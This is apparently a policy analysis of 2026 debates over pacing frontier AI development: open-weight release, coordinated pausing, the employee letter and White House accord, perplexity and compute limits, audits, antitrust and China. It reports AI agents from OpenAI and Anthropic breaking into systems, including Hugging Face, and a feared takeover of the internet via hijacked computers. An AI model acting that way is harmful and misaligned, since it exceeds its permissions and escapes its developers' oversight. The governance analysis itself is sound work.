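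The main objection to open release is that it gives a dangerous model to everyone. Users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Forethought wants strong security at AI projects partly because theft would spread dangerous abilities, especially where AI helps attackers more than defenders. Open release would spread the same abilities without a theft. Konwinski accepts that stronger systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and says openness should not come "at all costs."

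The delay between closed and open models reduces this danger. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the same delay applied to Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, open models of similar ability would have been due by about November. Defenders would have had half a year to repair their software. That is useful, but probably not long enough for many hospitals and small companies.

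The same delay makes open models a weaker check on the leader. A six-month-old model keeps prices down and gives customers an alternative, but it may not be much protection against a company whose newest system can do things no older one can. To restrain such a company, open models would have to be close to the frontier, where releasing them is also most dangerous.

Releasing a model openly also doesn't give people the chips to run it. If two groups have the same model but one has a hundred times as much computing power, it can run about a hundred times as many copies. In a contest that depends on the number of AI workers, that group would still have the advantage.

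Open models do not clearly make coups less likely either. They reduce exclusive access, and outsiders can study them for hidden loyalties. But a head of state who wanted obedient AI could take a published model and train it to stop refusing orders, without its developer's help. Rules that a lab builds into a closed model are harder to remove, at least for people outside the lab.

Konwinski's actual proposal avoids some of these problems. He wants a research commons in which scientists from universities and companies would share computing power and have access to state-of-the-art models. Public money and philanthropy would help pay for it. Its budget would be smaller than those of the biggest labs, but he thinks having fewer resources could lead researchers to safety methods and model designs that those labs overlook.

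A commons could let many independent experts examine a powerful model without publishing its parameters. That would help catch hidden loyalties and mistakes that one lab's staff keep missing. But someone would have to decide which researchers to admit and which findings to withhold. Researchers would still need permission to work there, which is Konwinski's complaint about today's frontier. If several universities and governments ran the commons, a rejected researcher could at least apply elsewhere.

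## Can competing developers slow down together?

A developer with a long lead can slow down alone and still finish first. The leaders in late 2026 are tied or a few months apart, so a lab that wants much more time for safety work needs its rivals to slow down as well. Executives at several labs said publicly in 2026 that they would like this. So far they have agreed to outside audits, but not to any limit on speed.

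### Two early designs

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

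OpenAI's charter lets the company decide how close a rival is to building AGI and whether that rival shares its values. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, even though Anthropic has caught up with it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders, so a condition about shared values was unlikely to make the two companies cooperate. The clause also works badly when two labs are tied, since each can wait for the other to stop competing.

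*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a trigger for pausing that does not depend on who is ahead. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and tell the other developers, who would pause too. They would study the danger, add precautions, and resume only once they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a law.

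Events in the summer of 2026 came close to testing the idea. Under the scheme, every lab would have paused the related work after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Instead, OpenAI paused some training in July and Anthropic did so by the end of August, each because of break-ins by its own models.

### From a letter to an accord

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would prefer a pause if everyone paused, but neither proposed one. That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" and criticised people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By June he was calling the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", mostly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security.

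After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request as one for tools to use if a slowdown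 ever becomes necessary.

The mild wording let people with very different views sign. Signers included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. According to a count relayed in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on headcounts from LinkedIn. xAI was notably absent. The letter shows that many senior people at rival labs want the option of slowing down, but it is not a poll of the industry.

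Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed this widely about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would start a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter letter would have had fewer and less important signatories, and that labs and governments have to build the tools before an emergency to have them during one.

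On September 3, five state lawmakers called on every frontier lab to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The lawmakers were the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in New York, California and Illinois. Under their proposal, the labs would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify it. It would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities, but the labs would decide how to measure each. The lawmakers said they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

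Three days later, Pachocki's essay admitted that labs could not keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The next weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in January, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which labs improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and that the group of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

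Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone effectively or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them longer. Today's models make better subjects, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. Every lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, similar to the access bank supervisors have at some banks. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and invited METR's staff in soon afterwards.

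#### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control:

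1. Staff monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. These measures are useful, especially the outside audit, but a company could follow all of them and still develop as fast as it liked. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to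 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

| | Limit on speed | Who would check | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 28 | None now, but tools to set one later | Left open | A request to the US government |
| Lawmakers' statement, September 3 | Yes, on terms the labs negotiate | Independent third parties | A request to the labs |
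| Amodei's essay, mid-September | Yes, in the second step | Evaluators working inside each lab | Anthropic committed itself to the first step only |
| White House accord, September 29 | None | An outside auditor or evaluator | A voluntary promise with no legal penalty |

By November, Amodei wanted a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined one with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

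### How would anyone measure speed?

To limit how fast they develop AI, the labs first have to agree on what to measure. Training compute looks like the natural choice because it requires chips and electricity, which are physical things an inspector can measure. California's frontier AI law already uses training compute and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Much of the frontier now seems to fall below that threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. One commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used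 more.

A fixed compute limit fails to cap capability because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Suppose better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, a rate made up for illustration. After two years, a lab that stayed at a limit of 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ operations with today's methods.

Small training runs are also easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, if they work at 40% of their top speed. They would draw about 40 megawatts, or 4% of the power of a gigawatt data centre. backslashN worries about how this affects Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. The plan would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If modest clusters can exploit them, inspectors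 would have far more clusters to watch.

Compute still matters because a lab needs a great deal of it to discover better methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Outsiders may therefore learn more by counting the compute a lab uses for all its research than by counting only what went into one model.

#### A limit on how well models predict text

Two weeks before Kaplan's post, Pachocki (2026) had proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's log-perplexity, also called *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a base model predicts text. He suggested that developers agree on common limits based on this score and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. For example, they might first have to develop a successor to today's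 method of reading a model's written reasoning.

This kind of measure accounts for better algorithms because it is based on what training achieved rather than what went into it. It also applies to models that no one outside the lab has seen yet.

The labs would have to move fast to set the first limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model was at about 0.73. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times the earlier rate of 0.022. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 a little over two months after the unreleased model, and 0.68 nearly four months after it. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would have taken more than a year.

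Scores from different labs are hard to compare because they are averages per token, and each lab splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 700 for prediction errors. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their averages are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit.

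Labs can solve that part by dividing the penalty by the number of characters. They would also have to test their models on the same text, and keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it. An outside evaluator could hold it.

Cheating is a harder problem, because a lab trying to stay under a limit wants a bad score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to assign those tokens such low probability that each receives a penalty of 20. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would then score about 0.89, which is worse than OpenAI's public models at the start of 2026, but it would still be nearly as useful. An evaluator who could examine the training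 process would catch such a crude trick, but there may be subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing.

The biggest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

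In a related objection, Kaplan argues that developers who cannot improve pretraining have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit lifts. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but that a complete system would have to make up for these weaknesses.

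Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's. In the economic models of racing, the outcome depends heavily on whether one firm's restraint leads its rival to show restraint too. Here OpenAI gave up information that helps its competitors, publicly explained why, and got a matching disclosure within two weeks. Sharing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this is only mild evidence that the labs would also match each other's delays.

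### Checking that everyone complies

Each lab would need to know that its rivals were keeping to the agreement, including in work they had not released. A limit that covered only public products would leave automated research inside the lab, the most worrying use of AI, unrestricted. It might also encourage labs to keep their best models for themselves.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their research is led by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to check its figures.

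The division of compute is probably the easiest of the three to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the model and the chip-hours. Auditors would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it.

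Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 66% to 20% would only reduce research to 55% of its former speed, if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's takeoff model. If the company's total compute also doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, research would have as much compute as before the cut after about ten months. A pacing agreement would therefore have to limit the amount of research compute or keep lowering its share.

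Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. They think that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. Much would still depend on how auditors distinguish safety work from capabilities research, since a team that makes models better at finding flaws in code, for example, may be doing both.

One auditor working inside several labs would have an advantage over separate auditors because it could tell each lab whether the others were complying without revealing how their models work. Labs care about keeping such details private. Anthropic, for example, redacted methods from METR's public report on its research.

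#### What happens to a lab that cheats

If firms agree voluntarily to slow down, the obvious way to punish a rival that breaks the agreement is to start racing again. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this threat keeps firms from breaking the agreement. But renewed racing harms everyone, including the public, and it can be triggered by mistake.

Suppose three labs each face a monthly check that wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. If every alarm restarted the race, the agreement would probably not last much more than a year even if nobody cheated. A better agreement would respond to an alarm with an investigation, then make any lab found cheating delay its next model by as much time as it gained, and end only as a last resort. Companies can't easily impose such penalties on each other, but a government can fine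 a company or order it to stop a training run.

#### Is it legal to agree?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. Good intentions do not make such agreements legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled.

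The carmakers' case helps explain why agreements between competitors are legally suspect. Four companies said they were cooperating on a safety problem, but the government thought they were doing so to avoid the expense of solving it. Outsiders might find it just as hard to tell why AI companies had agreed to release models less often.

A company may slow down on its own, though, and may say so in public. This could be why Pachocki's limits, as Kaplan describes them, are ones that labs "could individually use". The legal risk grows as labs promise each other more. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as a major obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised it again when he signed the July letter. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support."

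Governments can protect a pacing agreement from antitrust claims in several ways. Congress could exempt the agreement from antitrust law, or set the limit itself so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Trump's signature on the September accord provides no such protection, but the accord needs little because it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

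### Would China slow down?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection, that the United States cannot pause because China won't, is strong against a long pause by American labs alone. However much they slow down, the extra time they gain before they lose the lead is equal to the lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after a year, during which the American labs make progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so they gain six months for safety work. If the American labs stop completely, the Chinese labs catch up after six months, and the gain is again six months.

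Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, so a slowdown by democracies alone would not gain that much time unless China also slowed down. Slower progress at the American frontier would slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models and copying published methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which would lengthen the lead further.

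Bessent's objection is weaker against an agreement that China would join, because American labs would only have to slow down if Chinese labs did. China's government has its own reasons to worry about AI systems that attack computer networks without orders. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Reporting an accident doesn't slow either country down, but they will need a channel like this if they are ever to discuss limits.

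Verifying Chinese compliance would be much harder than putting METR staff in a San Francisco office. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies cannot deal with a danger as large as the one Amodei describes, and recommends a United Nations process that draws on decades of arms control between distrustful rivals. But AI chips are harder to find than missile silos, which are difficult to move, because a cluster of 29,000 chips could sit in an ordinary commercial data centre. An agreement with China might need to inspect the places that use chips and also track the chips from the factories of the very few companies that make most of them.

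Asking China to cooperate is also in tension with denying it chips. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that pacing is a way to preserve the American lead, which Amodei says he wants to keep.

### Who gains from a slower race?

Anthropic, the company that called most loudly for pacing in September, was also ahead of its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial rivalry makes the risks worse, but objects to letting Amodei and the industry set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that society should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is sincere.

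Pacing could be profitable for the leaders. A lab that trains fewer models saves money and can use the spare chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that paces, serving customers takes 51% of its compute. If every leading lab did this, none would have to fear that a rival's new model would soon make its own seem outdated, and prices might fall more slowly. Audits and embedded evaluators would also take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's.

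A limit at the frontier stops only the companies that have reached it. If Anthropic and OpenAI could not go beyond a certain level for a year, Meta, xAI and open-weight developers could use that year to catch up. A company that only wanted to stay on top would be unlikely to want such a limit. How much a limit protects incumbents would depend on its terms. One that applied to any model above a given level of ability, with no licence required below it, would tend to help followers, while one that restricted each company's growth from its current position would preserve the current order.

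The labs' incentives also suggest a practical answer to Karpf's question about who decides. The labs know the most about their models, so any rule-maker needs their help. But they also gain or lose billions depending on where the limit falls, which is a good reason for a government to set the limit after hearing from the labs' customers and smaller rivals.

The industry has often opposed rules it says it wants in principle, which is another reason for doubt. In 2025 Congress considered a freeze on state AI laws. According to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), its supporters included leading technology companies, and they argued that the country needed a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. The Senate rejected the freeze 99 to 1. According to Alex Bores, OpenAI has also resisted state audit rules.

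A company can support a national rule and oppose fifty different state rules without contradicting itself, and it can oppose a badly written bill without opposing regulation. But Congress has not passed a national framework, so in practice the companies that opposed state laws have been asking for fewer rules now in exchange for better ones that may never pass. Lobbying records also differ between companies and over time, so a reference to "leading technology companies" does not show what any particular lab did.

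Amodei's November outline commits Anthropic to more than the July letter did, because in it he says the law should include speed limits. But the outline is early, and the arguments over measurement leave much room to make a limit strict or meaningless. A lab could support a limit in principle and then lobby for one so high that it wouldn't constrain its next three models.
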